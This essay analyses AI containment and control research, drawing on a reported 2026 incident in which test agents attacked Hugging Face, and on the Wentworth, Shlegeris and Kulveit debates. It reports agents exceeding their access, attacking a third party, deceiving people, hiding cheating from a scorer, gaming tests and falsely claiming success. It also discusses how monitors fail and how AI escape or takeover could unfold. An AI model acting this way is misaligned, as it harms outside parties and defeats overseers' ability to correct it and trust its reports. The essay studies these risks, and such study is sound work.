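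Impossible tasks do not explain all the failures, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also found a fault in its instructions that made other agents believe the task had no legitimate solution.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks better barriers are not enough when agents have motives like these. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and that, if they still have the same motives, they will try their hardest to find holes. She wants laboratories, researchers and governments to develop minimum standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat.

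This is close to Yudkowsky's objection that developers should not run a search and rely on it to fail. Cotra gives it a more practical basis because she starts from agents that did search for ways out, for days. But her conclusion also depends on the premise that defences will not improve as fast as the agents do, and an attack that took place while the best monitors were off can't establish that.

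Some evidence suggests that changing motives would help. Several agents found the message board, recognised that the others were attacking a real company, and refused to join in, although they had the same opportunity. But such scruples could be fragile. One agent paused because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to and gave it six minutes. Developers would need to instil motives that survive this kind of pressure, and they would still have the old problem of checking that they had done so.

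The three explanations are compatible, and OpenAI accepts more than one of them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Less capable agents could not have carried out the attack, agents content to report that a task was impossible would have had no reason to try, and working monitors might have stopped it. Laboratories can fix the monitoring soonest, so Klonick's explanation is the most useful for the next round of tests. Cotra's becomes more important as agents become more capable while keeping the same motives.

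### Whether this was scheming

Containment research mainly prepares for scheming, which the agents' behavior in July partly resembled. They knew the attack was outside their task, joined it anyway, and tried to hide evidence of cheating.

However, the agents were hiding it from a scoring program. According to Greenblatt, they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". When the investigators looked for cases of this, a typical example of the worst was an agent that gave a misleading description of a harmful software change. The agents also wrote openly about their plans in their chains of thought. Cotra says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, though she thinks they easily could have if they had been concerned about human investigators.

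AISI's case came closer in one respect, because the agent lied to real people and edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it. It was still trying to solve the exercise, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product. Anthropic also found no evidence that a model in its incidents was pursuing a goal of its own.

So these agents were adversaries for the purposes of containment, even though they were not schemers in the full sense, because wanting a passing score was enough to make their developers' restrictions an obstacle. Supporters of containment can fairly cite this as a reason to build barriers against hostile AI, even if they doubt that any current model is secretly plotting. The cases also weaken the hope that fear of getting caught will deter an AI. Most of the agents that joined the July attack don't seem to have weighed that risk much, except where it affected their score.

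Cotra goes further, writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, and she thinks such a group might gradually gain control of the company's work. She makes clear that this is a personal impression, and the later steps require agents to pursue a shared aim for much longer than a test lasts. One reader of her essay suggests more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. That describes the July incident well enough, but it isn't very reassuring, because a more capable agent with a longer task might find the same methods useful.

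### Investigators who relied on AI

The account of the agents' goals depends on an investigation by three people, who spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents at work. Many of the records were millions of tokens long. The investigators couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an agent's plainly malicious act was malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

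OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the early signs in May and the later takeover of its own computers. It could also remove confidential information before publication. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models. They admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

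The basic facts about the attack are fairly secure because they also appear in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records, but the claims about motive are less so. OpenAI emphasizes agents looking for solutions online more than METR does, although it agrees that worries about the scorer led many of them to continue. For AI control, the episode illustrates how soon a laboratory may have to depend on work by untrusted models. The investigators knew it was risky to have a model under suspicion examine the evidence, but they had no other way to finish in time.

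### Failure rates and missing cases

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but this low rate doesn't measure how often a barrier would stop an agent that was looking for a way through. The total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in most of them it may never have tried.

AISI's figures look much worse. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. But these runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's case has the same problem on a larger scale. Once a few agents had found a way out, hundreds could follow, so the 700 attackers do not represent 700 separate failures of the sandbox. The disclosures also lack a representative sample of tests that went well, since companies have little to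 announce when a barrier holds.

None of these tests used the kind of containment that AI control researchers recommend, with monitors designed to catch a hostile AI and people ready to stop it. But the tests do provide evidence about how people respond when an agent misbehaves. The earlier calculation about repeated attempts gave a low overall risk only on the assumption that the laboratory ends the deployment as soon as it catches its agent. OpenAI's staff saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May and dealt with an outage that agents had caused in early July, but testing continued. Even excellent detection would do little to reduce the risk if the laboratory responded this way.

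OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity. This is much closer to the response assumed in the calculation, provided that people follow the rule when a pause would be disruptive.

The hardest case for containment is an AI that behaves well until it has a good chance of success, and these incidents are poor evidence about it. The agents in July were not patient. They crashed a system, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and attacked another company for the sake of a test score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to ask whether an agent would have done something even more severe in other circumstances. Records of what agents did can answer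 that only in part. An agent waiting for a better opportunity would have had no reason to join the attack, and the investigators could have missed it because they selected records by looking for agents that had used the message board.

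## The argument that containment addresses the smaller part of the risk

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth argues that even perfect containment would leave most of the danger in place, because most of it comes from later, stronger AI and from failures in which no AI is plotting against anyone.

### Wentworth's premises

Wentworth begins with a deliberately simple model that has only two stages, early transformative AI and superintelligence. His argument runs as follows:

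1. Superintelligence will probably kill people or permanently disempower them unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems, and nobody yet knows how.
2. Early transformative AI is much weaker, so it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe of that size itself.
3. Early AI therefore matters mainly because developers may ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.
4. Its answers will be hard to check, because nobody can build a superintelligence to test them on without risking everyone's life.
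5. AI systems often produce slop, meaning work that looks sound on inspection but does not solve the problem, with no intent to deceive.
6. The likeliest route to disaster is therefore that developers accept slop as a solution and go on to build a superintelligence.
7. Containment stops an AI from deliberately doing harm, so it does not prevent this.

Wentworth adds that many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 2 and 20 per cent because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds those figures sensible for that danger but thinks they leave out most of the total risk.

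### How slop could pass for a solution

In Wentworth's main scenario, a laboratory notices that its new AI greatly speeds up research, and the alignment team asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a plausible plan. The team has worked only on present-day systems, so it would struggle to spot the plan's flaws. The laboratory adopts the plan, lets its AI systems improve themselves, and finds out too late, if at all, that the plan doesn't work. The laboratory's coding agent could contribute to this failure without lying or trying to get past any barrier.

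Wentworth lists several variations. The AI may flatter researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. Researchers may ask the AI to attack its own proposal and receive arguments that satisfy them but contain a fatal gap, since convincing a few people is easier than solving the problem. Someone may correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming, but wrongly take this as evidence that its work is good. In other versions the technical work hardly matters, because the company's leaders never ask for it, want it only for show, or end up with a simplified version that fails.

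One commenter objected that no technical research can fix bad leadership, and that the remaining failures threaten every kind of safety research, so they are no reason to single out control. Somebody replied that good technical understanding does help organisations. Once engineers understood electricity well, companies and regulators found it much easier to act on that knowledge. This reply is plausible for a company that tries to be safe and makes mistakes, but less so for one whose leaders never seek technical advice.

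Real development will probably pass through more than two stages, but Wentworth argues that this does not make the problem easier. The last AI before superintelligence has to solve the alignment of superintelligence, the one before that has to make its successor able and willing to do so, and so on back to the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five such steps, and that each has an 8 per cent chance of failing through slop that nobody notices and a 2 per cent chance of failing through sabotage. All five steps succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Containment that eliminated sabotage would raise this to 66 per cent, while eliminating slop would raise it to 90 per cent. If sabotage were the more common failure, containment would help more than eliminating slop.

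Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI make a similar argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They describe a series of agents in which each generation helps produce the safety assessment for the next. They argue that even if the first generation isn't scheming, the laboratory could become confident in an assessment that is badly wrong. Most sciences recover from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. A laboratory that wrongly judges its next AI to be safe, however, may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

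Wentworth doubts that control research will produce many lessons that carry over to superintelligence, which might still have made it worth doing. He imagines future systems that reason at such length that their chain of thought resembles the records of a whole society, too much for anyone to read. Some of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. The text would also be a poor guide to what the system did, much as a charity can talk constantly about poverty while its work has quite different effects.

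### What each kind of research could save

One commenter put numbers into Wentworth's model and came to a different conclusion. Suppose early AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 99 per cent chance. Humanity has to survive both stages:

0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9 per cent

The commenter assumes that a billion dollars buys about the same improvement in either field, roughly doubling the odds of getting through the stage in question. If the money goes to control, the early risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent:

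0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95 per cent

If it goes to the alignment of superintelligence, the later risk falls from 99 to 98 per cent:

0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8 per cent

Alignment research adds 0.9 percentage points and control adds 0.05, so alignment does 18 times as much good. These figures illustrate Wentworth's point that making the first stage safer achieves little if humanity is almost certain to fail at the second.

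The result depends heavily on the later risk. The table below varies only that figure, keeping the assumptions that control halves the early risk and that alignment research doubles the odds of surviving superintelligence.

| Risk from superintelligence | Survival with no extra money | With a billion for control | With a billion for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | **1.8%** |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | **60%** |
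| 10% | 81% | **85.5%** | 85.3% |
| 5% | 85.5% | **90.3%** | 87.7% |

Control becomes as valuable as work on the other risk when the two risks are about equal. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be fairly safe should therefore care more about control than Wentworth does.

The commenter still wants to spend billions on both, even with the later risk at 99 per cent. An extra 0.05 percentage points is a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving everyone now alive. For 8 billion people, that averages 4 million lives saved, at $250 each. On these assumptions, control is an excellent use of money, though alignment is a better one.

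This answers the question for a donor who can afford both, but it is less help to a researcher, who can't work full-time on two things. Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, proposes that people move between the fields until extra effort in either reduces the risk by the same amount. He thinks many alignment researchers should therefore switch to control, which he considers tractable and neglected. The commenter's calculation assumes that the two fields are equally tractable and neglected. A large change to that assumption could reverse the result, though a modest one couldn't. If a billion dollars raised the chance of surviving superintelligence only from 1 per cent to 1.05 per cent, control would be the better investment.

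The calculation also treats the stages as separate. If control improved the safety research that early AI does, it would reduce the later risk too. Some critics think control could instead increase that risk by hiding warning signs.

### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris accepts Wentworth's description of control's limits, but he finds the argument very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20 per cent of all safety research effort. Preventing a scheming AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale seems to him "quite robustly good", and he feels that sceptics should have to show why people can ignore the problem. He concedes that he has not justified a figure in detail, which would require difficult forecasts, such as whether an escaped AI might drive developers to build a superintelligence they would otherwise have put off.

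Shlegeris's strongest point against Wentworth is that an AI could sabotage research. If the coding agent deliberately planted faults in its alignment work, the laboratory would receive a false solution because of the kind of sabotage that control researchers study. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as a control problem, so Wentworth's last premise is too broad, though it remains true of an agent that does bad work in good faith.

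Another commenter argued that early AI may only need to build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which would be easier than solving the alignment of superintelligence. Developers could then hand that harder problem to the successors. But somebody would still have to judge whether the successors are trustworthy, and slop could corrupt that judgement too.

About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their central disagreement but never argued it out. He expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. In the original exchange, Wentworth had suggested, among other reasons, that simply reading an AI's chain of thought might work well enough, or that scheming AIs might fail because they don't fully cooperate with one another.

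Both suggestions look weaker now that OpenAI's newer models have more control over their written reasoning and hundreds of its agents have cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents weren't schemers in the full sense, so the disagreement is still open, and most of the argument about priorities depends on which side is right.

### Studies that their judges rejected

Wentworth's premise about slop is easier to test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000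 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers' findings weren't yet public. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

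The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with sensible ideas but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, inconclusive experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The same mistake would be dangerous in safety research, where a brief search for signs of scheming could lead to a claim that there are none.

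When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Both models now have successors, and the researchers plan to test newer models.

Other evidence also supports Wentworth's case. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The report is based on experience, not a controlled study, but Redwood developed AI control and has no obvious reason to help Wentworth's case. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7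 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples.

This evidence supports the premise that AI produces slop, but not yet the premise that people will accept it. The graders in the NeurIPS study weren't fooled, and the AI reviewer that each agent could consult didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents gave it too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results.

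But the graders had spent months on the same questions and already had their own answers. A team checking a plan for aligning superintelligence would have neither advantage. The study therefore shows that experts can recognise poor AI research when they know the problem very well, which is the easiest case for Wentworth's opponents.

### Studies that passed their tests

AI has done much better where progress is easy to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

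Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then tried ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. A separate program scored the results on three to five tests by how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

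share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 60 to 70 out of 100 would close a quarter of the gap. The researchers combined the shares closed on each test using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and then takes a root. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

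The best methods reduced all ten failures without eliminating them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap. The methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a further check.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with experience in safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers don't treat this as a direct contest. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

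Another experiment resembles a link in Wentworth's chain. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. So an AI can already usefully help align a slightly more capable one, at least when people have already defined the faults and built a way to measure them.

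### Why measurable success doesn't settle the matter

The agents succeeded because people already knew what deception and sycophancy look like and could write tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this for failures that will appear only in a superintelligence. Where no test exists, their agents have nothing to improve against, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Given these limits, the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is too broad. Anthropic also cautions that its evaluations only approximate misalignment in real use, and that it didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

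One commenter asked Wentworth why it wouldn't be reassuring if an AI made testable discoveries in physics or biology, since that would show it can produce more than slop. The answer in the discussion was that the same AI might still produce slop about alignment. Training rewards answers that evaluators approve of, and their approval mostly follows the truth when they can check an answer but partly follows their biases when they can't.

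Bowkis and colleagues identify two judgements of this kind that every safety assessment needs. Researchers have to decide what a test on today's models implies about a more capable AI in real use, and they have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Twenty reassuring studies are much weaker evidence than they seem if copies of one model did them all, for the same reason that three monitors with a common weakness may be no better than one.

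Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) offers the most developed reason for hope. It sorts research by how people judge it. In some work, the goal is to improve a number, as it was for the agents in Anthropic's study. Some resembles ordinary science, where people can run experiments and test predictions. The rest is conceptual, like philosophy, and people can judge it only by thinking about it, which has a much poorer record of producing agreement and clear progress. Carlsmith believes that much alignment research is ordinary science, so developers should be able to automate it fairly safely. They could then use large amounts of that work to improve how they judge the conceptual part, for example by studying how an AI's behaviour on tasks they can check predicts its behaviour on tasks they can't.

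This is a better plan than asking an AI for a solution and hoping to recognise a good one. It also fits the evidence that AI does well at the first kind of work and badly at open-ended questions. Its success depends on how much of the problem is conceptual. One reader who replied to Xu's post overstated this by calling the whole approach a bet that alignment has no philosophically confusing or hard-to-verify parts. Carlsmith expects such parts and hopes to get better at checking them, but he says that problems of evaluation could defeat the plan and that developers may not leave enough time for it.

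### When slop resembles sabotage

Wentworth's case relies on separating slop from scheming, but in practice the two can look much alike. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining faults in the coding agent's work could then resemble those a saboteur would have chosen, even though the agent never meant to deceive anyone.

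Some control tools may therefore help with both. In the Anthropic study, monitors read the agents' code, written plans and work records, and identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

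Other tools work only against an AI that is lying. Shlegeris suggested asking an AI the same difficult question twice in different words and having it explain its reasoning each time, since an AI that was making up an answer would struggle to invent the same convincing mistake twice. The objection in the discussion was that some mistakes recur every time. If most experts in a field believe something false, a model that has learned to give answers experts approve of will repeat their error however often anyone asks.

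Scheming would still make the laboratory's task harder than slop alone would. Carlsmith notes that a scheming AI could withhold good research as well as supply bad research, so even reviewers who caught every error might never see the best work it could do. Scheming could also make AI seem worse at safety research than at other subjects, and the laboratory would have trouble telling whether the subject was difficult or the AI was holding back.

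## Whether containment hides warnings and makes later failures worse

Wentworth argues that containment does too little good. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argues that it could do harm, because it may stop the small public failures that would otherwise frighten people into acting. He thinks containment makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is going badly, his reasoning is roughly this:

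1. An AI that tries to seize power has to get past much more than its developer's barriers. Governments and other institutions would resist it, and no single agent can easily overthrow, say, the Chinese government.
2. Society would therefore have stopped most of the rogue AIs that containment can stop.
3. When society stops one, people notice. The event is a warning shot, a visible but survivable failure that leads people to take a danger seriously.
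4. When containment stops one, it happens inside a company that has strong reasons to play it down.
5. Developers carry on building more capable AI until one gets past the barriers.
6. The first failure the public sees then comes from a stronger AI, which society may be unable to stop.

Suppose the laboratory catches its coding agent trying to copy itself to an outside server. The engineers fix the vulnerability, and the company announces, in Kulveit's parody, that "our safety systems performed as designed". If the agent had escaped and spent a week clumsily looking for money and helpers, the world might have heard about it.

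Kulveit calls this mostly a guess about how things will go. He also exempts barriers based on formal methods, which he thinks have a better chance of working on more capable AI.

### The dam and the air crash

Kulveit compares containment to a dam that can hold yearly, five-year and ten-year floods but not a fifty-year flood, which it may make worse by bursting. Because the river seems safe, people build houses beside it, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

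The houses stand for whatever people do because they feel safe. A laboratory whose agent has caused no trouble for a year may give it more access, and investors may put more money into the next model. In July 2026, OpenAI showed false assurance on a small scale when it resumed testing after closing only the route to the internet that its security team knew about.

The danger is smaller if people know the limits of containment. Advocates of AI control say openly that their methods may not hold a superintelligence, and society could limit AI development accordingly, as a town can forbid building on a flood plain. But the people who state these limits often don't decide how fast to build AI.

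Kulveit's other example is aviation. He argues that governments acted on air safety only after people had died, even when experts already knew about the problems. Accidents led to public regulation, so safety no longer depended on which companies chose to fix a fault. This supports his view that private knowledge of a danger is often not enough. But aviation could learn this way because no crash, however terrible, stopped people from making the next aeroplane safer.

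### Failures that nobody outside would see

In the longest reply, a commenter who works on control took the concern seriously but doubted that it made control harmful overall. The commenter thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence about misaligned AI were to avoid looking for it. If monitors catch the coding agent sabotaging a safety test, they produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.

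Much of what a hostile AI might do would also be invisible from outside the company. It could sabotage research, or run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers, which the commenter calls a rogue internal deployment. If the company didn't catch these problems itself, no one would. Of the strategies the commenter considered, only an escape seemed likely to cause much more alarm if it went further before anyone stopped it.

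A capable AI would also have reason to wait before escaping. The commenter does not expect AI to escape and kill people until it has a plausible chance of taking over, and by then a warning would come too late. Kulveit's argument depends on events that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that carry little risk of catastrophe. The commenter can imagine a weak AI escaping and doing obvious damage with almost no chance of gaining power, but thinks this is unlikely.

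Kulveit expects incidents of every size. He thinks it is much harder to seek power invisibly than visibly, so even quite clever AIs will make mistakes. He would rather see the less clever ones make them. He cites Sydney, the erratic personality of an early Microsoft chatbot, which alarmed people outside the laboratories and attracted supporters who wanted to "free" it. He believes proper control would have prevented all this. The commenter doubted that Sydney had done much to change society's response.

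The attack on Hugging Face favours Kulveit here, because it comes close to meeting all three conditions. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have raised the alarm in time, people responded strongly, and the agents were mainly trying to get a test score. However, the agents were not patient schemers. The commenter had allowed for AI that causes chaos without a long-term plan, but was more worried about AI that has one.

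### Who "we" are

Much of the disagreement was about who "we" refers to in the claim that "we" will catch an AI. The commenter meant the AI company, and later conceded that "we" was probably a poor choice of word. Kulveit replied that there is no unified "team humanity", and that evidence held by a company's safety team is very different from evidence held by the public. He did not expect a laboratory to shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work.

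He also expects AI to gain a lot of influence over the people who work with it, for instance through long conversations about alignment. He therefore suspects that defences between AI companies and the rest of the world matter more than defences between a company and its AI.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 somewhat supports his pessimism, because the company kept testing after the early signs in May and paused some of its training only after the attack became public.

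### Letting harm happen for its lesson

Another commenter wrote that it seems "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit answered that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots. The commenter replied that Kulveit still seemed to be asking people not to avert them, and revised the dam example. In the new version, several houses already stand by the river and a flood is coming, but somebody who could protect them refuses because a dam might encourage other people to build there. The commenter distrusts plans that depend on predicting other people's mistakes, since they make it easy to fool oneself.

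A commenter also asked Kulveit whether he would want developers to publish the weights of an AGI, since that should produce even more visible accidents. The commenter thought publishing the weights could kill a great many people and make it very hard to slow AI development afterwards.

Kulveit's prediction could still be true, but these objections limit what people may do about it. A laboratory that let its agent attack a stranger's company to educate the public would seriously wrong the stranger. Anyone Kulveit persuades should first look for ways to publicise the attempts that containment stops.

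### Postponing a failure that will happen anyway

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more general argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be irresponsible to give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

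1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures increase the power AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.
5. They should therefore not adopt the safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle. Anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to decide which premise to give up.

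A small example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose AI passes through three levels of power, and containment makes early failures less likely and late ones more likely:

| Level at first failure | Units of harm | Chance without containment | Chance with containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10% | 60% |
| **Expected harm** | | **136** | **631** |

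Containment more than quadruples the expected harm, although it never causes a failure.

Optimists deny the first premise, because they think safety measures might improve fast enough to prevent failure altogether. In the example, containment would have to prevent failure in more than 78 per cent of cases to bring the expected harm below 136. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become that reliable, because such measures depend on fallible people and devices. Each step towards perfection is also harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety measures kept pace with the danger on average, they would sometimes fall behind.

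Others accept that AI will fail but deny the second premise, because they expect to limit the damage. If people used the time containment gained to cut the harm of a level 3 failure from 1,000 units to 150, the expected harm with containment would be 121. Cappelen and colleagues reply that repairing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that deaths cannot be undone. But they concede that some measures do both. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. A barrier that lets engineers catch the coding agent halfway through an escape may also do both, so the argument does not clearly count against it.

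The third kind of reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, looks beyond the first failure. It denies the second premise, that a worse first failure means a worse outcome overall. Cappelen and colleagues say it challenges the third premise, but a holist can agree that containment postpones the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and nobody can save the town or the city. Saving the village makes the first attack much bigger, but people should obviously save it.

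The same reasoning changes the numerical example. If failures at every higher level follow the first one, the expected total is 1,096 units without containment and 1,041 with it. Containment now does slightly better because it prevents some of the early harm. To do worse, it must deprive people of a lesson. Let *r* be the probability that the first failure leads people to prevent all the later ones. The expected totals are then:

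Without containment: 136 + 960 × (1 − r)

With containment: 631 + 410 × (1 − r)

The second term in each line is the expected harm from later failures. With these numbers, containment makes things worse if *r* is more than 10 per cent.

This calculation still assumes that people learn nothing from the attempts containment stops. In half of all cases in the example, containment turns a level 1 failure into a stopped attempt followed by a level 3 failure. If a public failure led people to prevent later ones half the time, containment would be the better option as long as stopped attempts led them to do so more than 44 per cent of the time. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people learn nearly as much from a stopped attempt as from a public failure.

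People might also learn too little from a mild failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether only a larger, later failure would persuade people to stop for good. They call this idea somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

### The response to the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of warning Kulveit had in mind. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have applied to the attack, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased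 model.

Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. At a hearing on 30 September, he argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

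In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

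Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions several calls from executives and employees for the government to intervene.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House called the accord "morally binding". Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed this at the hearing, saying companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound. The companies made more specific commitments in December, agreeing to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January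 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from November's congressional elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This is weak evidence of concern about rogue agents, because the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

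By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator and give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. But it was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

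One reader of Kulveit's essay had predicted that society would hardly respond to strange AI behaviour, and would act only when people started losing jobs in large numbers. The reaction in 2026 counts against this, since an attack that killed nobody led to investigations, an industry accord and much tougher bills. But the reaction did less to constrain developers. Nearly five months after the attack, none of the three bills had become law, and OpenAI had released more capable models. Kulveit's premise that public failures prompt action therefore looks right, but the action may come too slowly to affect the next few generations of AI.

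### Would a stopped attack have become public?

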